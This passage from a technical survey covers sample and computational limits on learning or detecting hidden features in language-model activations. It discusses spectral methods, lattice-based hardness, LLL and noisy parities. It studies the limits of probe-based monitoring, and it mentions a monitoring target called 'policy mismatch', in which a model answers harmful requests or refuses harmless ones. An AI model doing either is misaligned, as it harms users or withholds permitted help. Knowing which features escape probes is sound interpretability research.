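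Damian and colleagues proved that for k > 1 the low-degree advantage goes to zero if D = (log d)² and N is at most d^γ for some γ < k/2. They counted only the degree in the activations and allowed arbitrary functions of the labels. They also proved that any statistical query algorithm making d^r queries needs N to be at least a constant times (d/r²)^(k/2)/λ_k². Without limits on computation, about d samples suffice, ignoring logarithmic factors and the strength of the signal, so there is a gap between d and d^(k/2) when k > 2.

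They matched the lower bounds with an algorithm. For k = 4 and yes-or-no labels, it averages the matrix

y·[(|x|² − d − 4)xxᵀ − (|x|² − d − 2)I]

over the activations. The expected value is a multiple of uuᵀ, so with enough data the leading eigenvector points roughly along u, and further steps refine it. The analysis predicts that this eigenvector begins to align with u at N = d²/(12λ₄²). In an experiment with d = 4,096 and a graded label with exponent 4, the eigenvalues and eigenvectors behaved as predicted.

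For activations of this width, the three features need samples of the following order:

| Feature is present when | k | Efficient algorithms | Unlimited computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| z is positive | 1 | d ≈ 4,000 | d ≈ 4,000 |
| z is within 0.674 of zero | 2 | d ≈ 4,000 | d ≈ 4,000 |
| z is between 0.5 and 1.608 in size | 4 | d² ≈ 17 million | d ≈ 4,000 |

Constant factors change these figures somewhat. For the sign feature, averaging yx over 4,096 activations gives a linear probe that is right about 71% of the time. Detection needs fewer activations than learning. With only 500, the squared length of the average is about 3.5 standard deviations larger than it would be under Q, but the probe is right only 59% of the time.

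For the magnitude feature, one can subtract the covariance matrix of the activations labelled "no" from that of the activations labelled "yes" and look for an eigenvalue that stands out. The low-degree threshold is d/(2λ₂²), or about 5,600 activations.

For the band feature, λ₄² is 0.113, so the eigenvector starts to align with u at about 12 million activations. At 17 million, their cosine should be about 0.5. With unlimited computation, a sample of order d/λ₄², or about 36,000 activations, would be enough. The efficient algorithm needs only about 7 × 10¹⁰ multiplications per pass over the data, so the main difficulty is getting the labels. Labelling 17 million activations is impractical for human annotators but feasible with a program.

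Wein (2025) observes in *Computational Complexity of Statistics* that such gaps occur in problems where the number of unknowns grows with the data, and tend to disappear when the dimension is fixed and the number of samples grows. A given model's width is fixed, so a feature with k = 4 is hard to learn but can be found with enough samples. At k = 6, the corresponding figure is 69 billion.

The claim that no efficient algorithm can do better is less certain than these bounds. Damian and colleagues derived it from the low-degree conjecture, which has since proved false in its general form. The bounds also assume some noise. If the label is a noise-free periodic function of z, for example, lattice algorithms can recover u from far fewer samples. Statistical query bounds can also overstate how many samples are needed. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026)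 describes a problem where such a bound predicts d² samples but gradient-based methods need only about d. The evidence for the claim is stronger for single-index models, because the two kinds of lower bound agree and a known algorithm matches them.

### The exponent and the degree of the probe

For yes-or-no labels, the exponent also determines when ordinary probe training works. For the magnitude feature, the linear rule "yes if z is above −0.674" is right 75% of the time. Logistic regression does not find this rule, because its expected loss is convex and has the same value at w and −w, so its minimum is at w = 0.

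The same happens when we run logistic regression on all polynomial terms of degree below k. At the best constant prediction, the gradient of the expected loss is the covariance between the label and each term. These covariances are all zero by the definition of k, so the constant prediction is optimal. A quadratic probe trained this way on the band feature therefore fits only noise, even though ranking activations by z² would give an AUC of 0.78.

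If a probe of degree ℓ reads a feature perfectly, the feature's exponent is at most ℓ. This is because the label is a threshold of a polynomial p(z), so it correlates positively with p and therefore correlates with at least one Hermite polynomial of degree ℓ or less. The bound still holds if a fixed fraction of labels, less than half, are flipped at random. If a linear probe reads a feature in this model perfectly, the feature has exponent 1, and efficient algorithms can learn it from about d samples. A gap requires a feature whose simplest exact probe has degree at least 3.

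This guarantee depends on the best probe's errors being random. In *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) studied labels that may disagree with the best linear rule in any pattern. To reach an error rate of at most 1 + c times that of the best rule, plus a small constant, they proved that statistical query algorithms need either exponentially many queries or answers accurate to about d^(−1/c²), up to a constant factor in the exponent, even with Gaussian inputs. A fairly accurate linear probe can therefore exist even when efficient training produces a much less accurate one.

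### Graded labels

Some labels have more than two values, such as a toxicity score from 0 to 100. A researcher can transform such a label before training, and the generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation can produce. *The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) points out that transforming a two-valued label cannot lower its information exponent. When y takes only two values, any function of y has the form a + by. The constant a contributes nothing to the weights on h₁, h₂ and so on, and b only rescales them.

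Transforming a graded label can greatly reduce the number of activations needed. Let the label be the score y = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, which has information exponent 4 and generative exponent 2. By the formula above, the order-4 method applied directly to this score needs about d²/12, or 1.4 million, activations. Thresholding the score at 3 instead selects the 1.4% of activations where |z| is above √6, or about 2.45. Within this group, the variance along u is about 7.8, against 1 in every other direction. Principal component analysis on the group alone starts to find u once the group contains about 90 activations, which requires roughly 6,200 in total.

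Reducing a score to a yes-or-no label can lose this advantage. Processing the labels cannot lower the generative exponent, but a badly chosen threshold can raise it. If we set the threshold on the same score at about 2.91 instead of 3, the group also includes activations with z near zero. Their small variance exactly offsets the large variance of the others, and the exponent rises to 4.

Some graded labels stay hard no matter how the label is transformed. The function z²e^(−z²) has generative exponent 4, and Damian and colleagues constructed a smooth function for each possible exponent. Adding Gaussian noise to a label weakens the signal but doesn't change the exponent.

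### How easily a high exponent disappears

The band feature has exponent 4 only because its edges satisfy an exact equation. If we move the upper edge from 1.608 to 1.7, the two classes have slightly different variances along u, and the covariance method needs about a million activations. With the edge at 2, it needs about 54,000. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) reports that labels without symmetry usually have generative exponent 1, and that labels that treat z and −z alike usually have exponent 2. Parities of several signs are the main natural exception.

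So exponents above 2 are unlikely to arise by accident in a feature that depends on one direction. Something would have to maintain the cancellation, such as training that penalises every quadratic probe, as the second text classifier's training penalised linear probes.

Heavy noise can produce a gap even at exponent 2. Defilippis and colleagues analysed graded labels made of a signal plus Gaussian noise, where the signal is the same for z and −z. If the signal is h₄(z), u can in principle be found with N/d of order 1/s, where s is the signal-to-noise ratio, but the best first-order iterative algorithms need order 1/s². At s = 0.01 and d = 4,096, these requirements are about 410,000 and 41 million activations, ignoring constants. If the signal has a nonzero weight on h₂, both requirements grow like 1/s, so this gap does not appear.

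### Features that depend on several directions

In a multi-index model, the label depends on a small, fixed number of directions. Algorithms can learn these directions in stages, using each one they find to simplify the next stage. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz, 2026) gives the example y = s₁ + s₁s₂s₃, where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the signs of projections onto three perpendicular directions. Finding all three at once through the product takes about d^(3/2) samples, or 262,000 at d = 4,096. But the first term makes s₁ easy to learn, and multiplying the label by s₁ leaves 1 + s₂s₃, which has exponent 2, so the whole problem needs only on the order of d samples.

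Damian, Lee and Bruna defined the generative leap exponent, k, as the exponent of the hardest stage. They proved a low-degree lower bound of about d^(k/2) samples and gave a matching algorithm that does not need to know how the label depends on the directions. The exponent is at most 2 for polynomials, for intersections of half-spaces (features present when several linear scores all exceed their thresholds) and for a fixed network of rectified linear units applied to the hidden directions. For any other function, it is also at most 2 after almost every linear mixing of the directions. These results describe how the sample size grows with d. The constants can be very large, and in one example they conjecture that the sample size grows exponentially with the number of directions.

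*Robust Learning of Multi-index Models via Iterative Subspace Approximation* (2025) covers noisy labels that take a few possible values. Its complexity measure essentially reduces to the generative exponent when the label depends on one direction and has no noise.

### What the Gaussian assumption does

The proof uses the Gaussian assumption twice. The assumption makes the distribution of activations the same in every direction. It also gives the identity that turned the likelihood ratio into a sum of powers of m, where d appears only through the angle between two random directions.

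Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, showed that the essential property is rotational symmetry. They derived lower bounds for every distribution that rotations leave unchanged, replacing Hermite polynomials with their counterparts on the sphere. Outside the Gaussian case, the method that needs the fewest samples is not always the fastest. In one family they constructed, the most sample-efficient method they found needs about d⁵ samples and d¹⁰ steps, while the fastest needs about d⁶ samples and d⁸ steps.

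Joshi and colleagues also found that the length of an activation affects the running time, although the length contains no information about u. The order-4 algorithm uses the length in the factor |x|² − d − 4. Rescaling every activation to length 1, a common step in machine learning, leaves the number of samples needed at d^(k/2) but raises the best running time from about d^(k/2+1) to d^k. For k = 4 and d = 4,096, the running time increases by a factor of about 4,000.

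In *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025) relaxed the symmetry assumption by allowing Gaussian inputs with different variances in different directions. They trained a single neuron by stochastic gradient descent, and their bounds replace d with an effective dimension computed from the covariance matrix. The width of the layer may therefore be the wrong value for d in these formulas when the activations' variance is concentrated in a few hundred directions.

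Diakonikolas and colleagues required only that events which are rare under a Gaussian remain rare under the actual distribution. Their algorithm divides the space into thin strips. Within each strip, the low-order moments in the unrestricted directions approximately match those of a Gaussian, so methods designed for Gaussian data apply. For a fixed number of half-spaces and a fixed c, the algorithm still runs in time polynomial in d, though the exponent can be large.

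## A hidden direction whose low moments match random noise

The methods of the previous section require labels. Suppose instead that a researcher has activations only from texts with some property, and wants to know whether these activations have anything unusual in common. In the simplest model, an activation x is standard normal in every direction orthogonal to a hidden direction u, and its projection z = u·x follows a different distribution A. Statisticians call the search for u non-Gaussian component analysis.

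If A has a nonzero mean or a variance other than 1, the average activation or the covariance matrix reveals u. The search is harder when A matches the standard normal distribution in its first k − 1 moments (the averages of z, z², and so on up to z^(k−1)) but differs in the average of z^k. For the activations with the band feature, k = 4, since their z⁴ averages about 1.4 instead of the Gaussian 3. The researcher has to analyze these activations separately, because all the activations pooled together are exactly Gaussian.

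### Why efficient methods need about d^(k/2) activations

The low-degree calculation follows the one for labelled data and gives a squared norm of the same form:

‖L‖² = E[(1 + a_k²m^k + a_{k+1}²m^{k+1} + …)^N].

Here m is again u·u′ for two independent random directions, and a_j is the average of the Hermite polynomial h_j(z) under A. The terms below k vanish because the moments match.

Expanding the N-th power gives one group of terms for each number t of activations that a polynomial can combine. Since m is of order 1/√d, the leading term for t activations is of order

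(t^(k/2−1)·N/d^(k/2))^t,

up to a constant factor inside the brackets. (For odd k, only even t contribute.) A polynomial gains nothing from an activation unless it has degree at least k in that activation's coordinates, so a polynomial of degree D can usefully combine at most D/k activations. If D is (log d)², the factor t^(k/2−1) is at most a power of log d, and the advantage stays small until N is within such factors of d^(k/2). A test with no limit on its degree can combine about d activations. With t = d, the expression in brackets becomes N/d, which gives the much lower threshold for unlimited computation.

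Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2024) describe the same gap in terms of algorithms in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*. Under mild assumptions on A, searching a fine grid of directions can find u from about d activations, but takes time exponential in d. With many more than d^(k/2) activations, a simple spectral method works. A lemma in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) shows that order d activations are also necessary. For the band feature at d = 4,096, it implies that no test using fewer than about 530 activations can have false-alarm and miss probabilities that sum to less than 0.2. The order-4 spectral method from the previous section, without the factor y, starts to find u at about 13 million activations.

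Researchers have proved similar lower bounds for algorithms other than low-degree polynomials. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues showed that with fewer than d^((1−ε)k/2) activations, sum-of-squares programs cannot tell the two cases apart, even if their degree grows almost as fast as √(log d). In *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Tensor PCA and Related Problems via Communication Complexity*, Dudeja and Hsu (2022) studied algorithms limited to s bits of memory, which they may update by any rule while passing T times over the N samples. They proved lower bounds on N·T·s for this problem and several related ones. For tensor problems, the bounds imply that gradient descent and the power method need more passes when the sample is too small.

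Tests that threshold a polynomial are harder to rule out, because a bounded advantage limits only the gap between the polynomial's averages under P and Q. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) proved the first lower bound that covers all such tests. Suppose that A matches an even number r of moments and that N is smaller than d^(r/4) by some power of d. If the polynomial's degree is at most a small power of d, the test's probabilities of answering "planted" under P and under Q differ by at most 0.11. For r up to 4, this bound adds nothing to the information limit of about d, so the theorem gives no useful bound for the band feature, which matches only three moments.

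The exponent r/4 is about half of what the low-degree calculation predicts, but no theorem that covers every A can improve on it. Diakonikolas and colleagues constructed an A that takes a value slightly above d^(1/4) with probability about d^(−r/4). An activation with this value is noticeably longer than a Gaussian one, because |x|² has a standard deviation of only about √(2d) in Gaussian data. Testing for one unusually long activation therefore succeeds with about d^(r/4) samples, up to logarithmic factors. The sum-of-squares theorem excludes this case because it applies only when the higher moments of A are not too large.

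### Thin parallel layers

In an extreme case of the problem, A is concentrated near many evenly spaced values, so the activations lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to u. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) studied these layers and a labelled version of them. LWE stands for learning with errors, the problem of solving noisy linear equations, which underlies many encryption schemes. Two numbers, γ and β, describe the layers. Neighbouring layers are about 2.5/γ standard deviations apart, and each layer is β/γ standard deviations thick. When β is small, the layers are thin compared with the gaps between them.

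Someone who knows u can easily recognise the layers. If s is the gap between layers, the score cos(2πz/s) averages about 0.97 on layered data with β = 0.1 and almost exactly 0 on Gaussian data when the layers are closely spaced. The low moments, however, barely differ from those of Gaussian noise. Averaging z² over evenly spaced layers is like approximating an integral of the bell curve by a sum, with an error that shrinks roughly as e^(−πγ²). The table uses the formula of Bruna and colleagues for perfectly thin layers. Its last column gives the sample size at which the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix starts to stand out for d = 4,096.

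| Gap between layers, in standard deviations | Reduction in variance along u | Activations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 50% | 16,000 |
| 1.7 | 2.4% | 7 million |
| 1.25 | 0.018% | 130 billion |
| 0.84 | 0.000000006% | 10²⁴ |

Halving the gap from 2.5 to 1.25 standard deviations multiplies the required sample by eight million. Bruna and colleagues proved that testing the covariance matrix takes time exponential in γ², so the test is faster than exponential in d if γ grows more slowly than √d. Their hardness result begins at γ = 2√d, which corresponds to a gap of 0.02 standard deviations for d = 4,096.

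### The reduction from lattice problems

A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of d given vectors. The shortest vector problem is to find the lattice's shortest nonzero vector, and the approximate version is to find one that is at most some factor longer. Lattice-based cryptography relies on the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a quantum one, can solve the approximate problem to within a factor polynomial in d. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, described this conjecture as widely believed but noted that nobody had shown the approximate problem to be NP-hard for the factors that matter here, so the conjecture is not known to follow from P ≠ NP.

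Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for detecting the layers would refute this conjecture. Their proof starts with the labelled version, in which each vector x comes with the fractional part of γ(u·x), plus a little noise. The label gives the position of x between two layers, but not which two layers they are.

Suppose we have a lattice and a target point t, and want to find the nearest point v of the dual lattice. (The dual lattice contains the points whose inner product with every lattice point is a whole number.) Write t = v + e, where e is an unknown short offset. The proof proceeds as follows:

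1. Draw random points y of the lattice, with probabilities that follow a bell curve.
2. Compute y·t for each one. Since y·v is a whole number, y·t and y·e have the same fractional part.
3. Add a little Gaussian noise, so that the points no longer lie exactly on the lattice. Each point now has a label that gives its position between layers perpendicular to e.
4. Use the assumed algorithm to find e, and subtract it from t to get v.
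5. Use a quantum procedure, which Regev introduced for the original LWE problem, to turn the ability to find v into shorter random lattice points. Then start again with these.

The cycle ends when the points are short enough to solve the lattice problem approximately. Each quantum step loses a factor of √d in length, so γ must be at least 2√d. The full proof requires an algorithm only to detect the layers, not to find their direction.

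Bruna and colleagues reduced the labelled problem to the unlabelled one by keeping only the vectors whose labels were close to zero. These vectors lie in slightly thicker layers than before. An algorithm that detects unlabelled layers would therefore solve the labelled problem and, through it, the lattice problem. An efficient algorithm that estimated the density of mixtures of Gaussians, even without identifying their components, would also detect the layers.

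Unlike a low-degree bound, this evidence is a reduction. An algorithm that succeeded on random layered data would also solve the hardest lattice instances. The argument does not use Hopkins's conjecture, so the refutations of that conjecture do not affect it. The quantum step can also be avoided, because *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) gives a direct reduction from ordinary LWE. Combined with earlier work, this reduction would turn a classical algorithm for the continuous problem into one for worst-case lattice problems.

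However, the reduction applies only to a narrow class of distributions. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues point out that such reductions exist only when A is essentially a mixture of Gaussians, and suggest that LWE may be the wrong starting point for other choices of A. For the band feature, the evidence of hardness still comes from restricted classes of algorithms. The theorem also describes how the difficulty grows with d, but gives no running time for a particular width such as 4,096.

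### A probe that exists but that training cannot find

Song and colleagues extended the hardness result to ordinary supervised learning. Each activation x is standard normal and has the label

y = cos(2πγ(u·x)) + noise,

where the noise is at most β in size. A probe with a single cosine neuron reads this label almost perfectly. It needs only d weights, the coordinates of 2πγu. With the more usual rectified linear units, a probe can draw the cosine as a zigzag. At γ = 128, which is 2√d for d = 4,096, the label goes through about 1,000 periods between z = −4 and z = 4. Each period needs two bends, so about 2,000 hidden units are enough.

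The labelled activations also contain enough information to find u. Song and colleagues analysed an algorithm that tries a fine grid of directions and counts how many labels agree with each one. For γ = 128 and noise of up to 0.0001, their formula gives a sample size of about 2.7 million activations. But the algorithm would have to try roughly 10^18,000 directions.

They proved that if γ is at least 2√d and β shrinks no faster than a power of 1/d, any polynomial-time algorithm that learns the label even slightly better than a constant prediction yields an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate shortest vectors. Such an algorithm would break the lattice conjecture. The result holds even if the learner does not output a cosine neuron, so switching to another kind of probe does not help. The theorem allows adversarial noise, but the proof also works for a kind of random noise whose distribution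 depends on x. Earlier work had already shown hardness for gradient-based and statistical query algorithms, even without noise in the labels.

A yes-or-no feature can be just as hard to learn. Suppose the activations with the feature lie in layers and those without it are Gaussian. If an efficient procedure could train a probe that beats chance on this feature, we could use it to detect layers in unlabelled data. We would label the unknown activations "yes", generate an equal number of Gaussian vectors labelled "no", train the probe and test it on fresh examples. If the unknown activations were Gaussian, the two groups would have the same distribution and no probe could beat chance. Beating chance would therefore reveal the layers, and Bruna and colleagues showed that detecting them is as hard as the lattice problem.

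If the lattice conjecture is true, a feature can have a small, accurate probe that no efficient training procedure finds. The probe has few parameters, but a polynomial would need a degree in the thousands to approximate it, because its cosine oscillates about a thousand times over the range of the data. No low-degree polynomial probe is therefore accurate on this feature, however it is trained. The generative exponent does not reflect this difficulty. It is 2 because the label has a nonzero correlation with z², but for γ = 128 that correlation is smaller than e^(−300,000).

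### How lattice basis reduction finds noise-free layers

All of these hardness results require some noise. Without it, the LLL algorithm, published by Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász in 1982, can find the hidden direction. LLL takes a basis of a lattice and produces a new basis of fairly short vectors. It runs in polynomial time, but the shortest vector it finds may be exponentially longer than the shortest one in the lattice.

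Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, applied LLL to an example with only two layers. Each activation has a projection of exactly 1 or −1 on u, with equal probability, and is Gaussian in the other directions. The projections of all N activations form a vector of plus and minus ones, which lies in the otherwise random subspace spanned by the d columns of the activation table. The first three moments of A match the Gaussian ones, so k = 4. Low-degree polynomials and the best earlier algorithms need about d² activations, up to logarithmic factors, while LLL needs d + 1. For d = 4,096, that is 4,097 activations instead of millions. Zadik and colleagues also proved that no method can reliably recover u exactly from d − 1 activations.

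A case with d = 2 shows how this works. Take the three activations

x₁ = (0.2, 1.1), x₂ = (−1.4, −0.2), x₃ = (1.16, 0.38).

Three vectors in two dimensions always satisfy a linear relation, here x₁ − 4x₂ − 5x₃ = 0. Their projections on u satisfy the same relation, so s₁ − 4s₂ − 5s₃ = 0, where each s is 1 or −1. The only solutions are (1, −1, 1) and its negative. The first gives u·x₁ = 1 and u·x₂ = −1, so u = (0.6, 0.8).

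With three activations, you can check all eight sign patterns by hand. With 4,097, there are 2^4,097 patterns, which is too many to check, but LLL can still find the correct one because the relation between the activations is known to many digits. The correct pattern is a very short whole-number solution, and other whole-number vectors that satisfy the relation equally well are so much longer that LLL can tell them apart from it, even though LLL approximates the shortest vector poorly. The method is still slow in practice. Song and colleagues give its running time as proportional to d⁶, multiplied by a factor that depends on the length of the numbers. For d = 4,096, d⁶ alone is about 5 × 10²¹.

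LLL can fail under noise because the correct pattern then satisfies the relation only approximately, and wrong patterns may satisfy it just as well by chance. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) calculates how much noise LLL can tolerate. With d + 1 activations, there is only one relation to satisfy. LLL may return any of about 2^(cd²) whole-number vectors, for some constant c, and some of them will come within about 2^(−cd²) of satisfying it by chance, so the noise must be smaller than that. With 2d activations, the correct pattern must satisfy d relations at once. Chance matches are then much rarer, and LLL tolerates noise of up to about 2^(−c′d), for a different constant c′. For the cosine label, Song and colleagues proved that LLL succeeds from d + 1 activations if the noise is below roughly e^(−d³), ignoring logarithmic factors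 in the exponent.

These tolerances are far too small for stored activations. For d = 4,096, 2^(−d) is about 10^(−1,233), whereas rounding a number to 32 bits introduces a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Zadik and colleagues point out that even noise that shrinks as a power of 1/d makes the method fail. Diakonikolas and Kane saw no conflict with Hopkins's conjecture because it concerned noisy data. With noise in the two-layer example, the prediction of about d² activations still stands, although it rests on low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds because the reduction from lattice problems needs many layers.

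Finding thicker layers would require a better lattice algorithm. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that their method cannot tolerate much more noise, because the vectors that LLL finds may be exponentially longer than the shortest one. An efficient algorithm that found vectors within a polynomial factor of the shortest length would probably tolerate far more noise, but it would also refute the conjecture that implies the layers are hard to find.

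## A feature that is the parity of other features

The hard features so far depended on position along one unknown direction. A feature can also be hard to read because it depends on how several ordinary features combine. Lee and Kondor give an example from safety monitoring that they call policy mismatch, which occurs when a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Exactly one of two features is then present, the risk in the request or the refusal in the response, so policy mismatch is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two.

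### Exactly one of two features

If each feature is coded as 1 when present and −1 when absent, the four combinations are the corners of the square in the earlier example, with yes and no swapped. The product of the two coordinates always gives the answer, but no linear probe is right on all four corners. When the combinations are equally common, both classes have mean (0, 0), so every linear score has the same average in each. The AUC is exactly 0.5 for any weights, because the scores in each class come in pairs s and −s. In Lee and Kondor's 64-dimensional version, the linear probe stayed at chance and a quadratic probe had a balanced accuracy of 100%.

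The linear rule "yes unless both features are present" puts a threshold on the sum of the coordinates and beats chance, since it is right in three cases out of four. Logistic regression doesn't find this rule, for the same reason it didn't find the 75% rule for the magnitude feature.

The result also depends on the features being balanced. If each is present in 10% of texts, independently of the other, then both are present in only 1%. The XOR differs from "at least one is present" only in that 1%, so a linear probe can detect it with 99% accuracy. A linear probe would also succeed if the network had already computed the XOR and stored it along its own direction. Only experiments can show whether language models do this.

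### Parities of more features

The parity of k features is true when an odd number of them are present. Up to a sign, it equals the product of the k coordinates. A product of fewer than k coordinates leaves at least one out, and flipping that one reverses the parity without changing the product. The product and the parity are therefore uncorrelated when the features are balanced and independent. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) states that no polynomial of degree below k has any correlation with a parity of size k.

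A perfect polynomial probe needs degree k. If the sign of a polynomial p matched the parity on all 2^k combinations, p times the parity would be positive everywhere, so its average would be positive. But that average is zero if p has degree below k. Lee and Kondor observed the same sharp transition in a related problem, where the labels alternate around a circle. For every N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N − 1 stayed at chance and could not fit the 2N training points, while probes of degree N were right on at least 98.5% of held-out points.

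A small probe can compute some high-degree features, including the parity of k features. This parity depends only on how many of the k features are present, and it alternates as that number rises. A neural-network probe with about k rectified linear units can compute it, just as a larger one could compute the cosine in the previous section.

### Finding the relevant coordinates

Now suppose a researcher does not know which features matter. Each activation x has d coordinates, all independent fair coin flips between 1 and −1. The label y is the product of k of them, except that some labels are wrong. The correlation between y and the true product is ρ, so a label is correct with probability (1 + ρ)/2. With ρ = 0.8, one label in ten is wrong. Under Q, the labels are coin flips independent of the activations.

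The obvious test for a candidate set of coordinates is to multiply the coordinates together, multiply the result by the label, and average over the activations. The average is close to ρ for the correct set and close to zero for every other set. A set with three of four coordinates right scores no better than one with none right, so a search cannot improve a guess step by step.

Parity is the standard hard case for statistical query algorithms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the classical result that learning arbitrary parities takes either exponentially many queries or exponentially precise answers. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations between any one query and all of them add up to at most 1. At d = 4,096 and k = 4, there are about 1.17 × 10¹³ candidate sets. If the answers are accurate to 0.01, roughly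 what 10,000 activations allow, each query can rule out at most 10,000 sets, so covering them all takes over a billion queries.

In the low-degree calculation, χ_S(x) is the product of the coordinates of x in a set S, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If S is the correct set, the likelihood ratio for one labelled activation is 1 + ρ·y·χ_S(x). For N labelled activations, it is the product of N such factors, averaged over all C(d, k) possible sets S.

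Multiplying this out gives one term for each set S and each group of t activations. The term is ρ^t times a product of t labels and kt coordinates, so its dataset degree is t(k + 1). Under Q, these products have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. Averaging over sets divides each coefficient by C(d, k), so its square is ρ^(2t)/C(d, k)². There are C(N, t) groups and C(d, k) sets, and adding up the squares gives

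Adv_D² = Σ C(N, t)·ρ^(2t) / C(d, k),

where t runs from 1 to the largest whole number not above D/(k + 1).

The table shows where the advantage reaches 1 for d = 4,096, k = 4 and ρ = 0.8.

| Dataset degree D | Activations combined in one term | Labelled activations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 18 trillion |
| 10 | 2 | 7.6 million |
| 15 | 3 | 64,000 |
| 20 | 4 | 6,400 |
| 25 | 5 | 1,700 |
| 30 | 6 | 710 |
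| 40 | 8 | 255 |

The polynomial for each row scores every candidate set, raises each score to roughly the t-th power and adds up the results, so evaluating it this way amounts to an exhaustive search. A high power makes the one correct set outweigh the trillions of wrong ones, just as a high power of a matrix made one eigenvalue dominate the trace.

### Why a fixed k counts as easy

An exhaustive search needs little data. With 200 labelled activations, the correct set agrees with about 180 labels, while the best of the wrong sets should agree with about 150. In general, a number of activations proportional to k·log d is enough.

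The number of candidate sets is less than d^k, which is a polynomial in d if k is fixed. Complexity theory therefore classes the problem as easy for every fixed k, and the low-degree prediction agrees, since polynomials of degree proportional to log d succeed with about log d activations. At d = 4,096, however, the cost rises quickly:

| k | Candidate sets |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 × 10¹³ |
| 6 | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ |
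| 8 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 3.6 × 10²⁹ |

A computing cluster can check 10¹³ sets, because each check takes only a few operations on packed bits, but 10²⁴ sets are too many. Collecting more data does not obviously help. The degree-10 method uses 7.6 million activations, but it has to compare about 3 × 10¹³ pairs of them.

Some algorithms are faster than trying every set. One splits the k coordinates into two halves. For k = 4, there are about 8.4 million products of two coordinates, and the algorithm looks for two whose product agrees with the label unusually often. *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (2015) uses fast matrix multiplication to find such a pair without comparing every pair. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (Chen, Shu and Zhou, 2024) gives the best running time at a constant noise rate as about (d/k)^(0.8k), which still has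 k in the exponent.

These figures assume balanced features. If each of the four features is present in only 10% of texts, the parity is correlated with each of them. Several hundred labelled activations would then be enough to identify which four coordinates matter, and a linear probe that checks whether any of the features is present would match the parity 95% of the time. As with the band feature, the difficulty depends on an exact cancellation, which is rare with ordinary features.

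### Parities of a growing number of features

If k grows with d, no fixed power of d bounds the number of candidate sets. With N = d^a activations, C(N, t) is at most d^(at), so the sum in the advantage formula stays small until t is close to k/a, and the polynomial needs a degree of about k²/a. For k = log d, this degree is of order (log d)² for any polynomial number of activations, which exceeds the (log d)^(1+c) that Hopkins's conjecture requires. Low-degree theory therefore predicts that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect the parity.

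Known algorithms are consistent with this. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition* reports that none runs in time d^(o(k)), so none reduces the exponent by more than a constant factor. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) describes finding a polynomial-time algorithm for any growing k, or proving that none exists, as a major open problem. Even an efficient algorithm for estimating how many coordinates the parity depends on would be a breakthrough, because it would yield an efficient algorithm that learns parities for some growing k.

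### Gaussian elimination

Without noise, the problem is easy for every k. Writing the coordinates and labels as bits turns multiplication into addition modulo 2. Let s_j be 1 if coordinate j belongs to the parity and 0 otherwise. Each labelled activation then gives a linear equation in the d unknowns s₁, …, s_d, and Gaussian elimination solves the system.

Take d = 3 and the activations (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), with labels 1, 1 and 0. The equations, all modulo 2, are

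s₁ + s₃ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Adding the first and third equations gives s₂ = 1. The second then gives s₃ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. The label is the XOR of the first two features.

For d = 4,096, about 4,100 activations determine the answer, and elimination takes around 7 × 10¹⁰ single-bit operations, or a few seconds. It works as well for a parity of 2,000 coordinates as for a parity of four. It also solves the detection problem, because when the labels are random, a system with ten more equations than unknowns has a solution only about one time in a thousand.

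Low-degree polynomials do not benefit from the absence of noise in this way. Removing the noise, by setting ρ = 1 in the advantage formula, only multiplies the number of activations needed by about the square of the original ρ, which is 0.64 in the example. *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) notes a similar limitation for statistical queries, whose lower bounds are the same with and without noise. Elimination succeeds by combining thousands of equations exactly, which averages cannot do and a polynomial could do only with a degree in the thousands.

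A single wrong label can ruin the result. If the third label in the small example is 1 instead of 0, the solution is s₁ = 0, s₂ = 0 and s₃ = 1, which gets every coordinate wrong. One can repeat the elimination on fresh samples until every label in one happens to be right, but the number of attempts grows exponentially with the noise. For 4,096 equations, it is about:

| Wrong labels | Attempts |
|---|---|
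| 0.1% | 60 |
| 1% | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10% | 10¹⁸⁷ |

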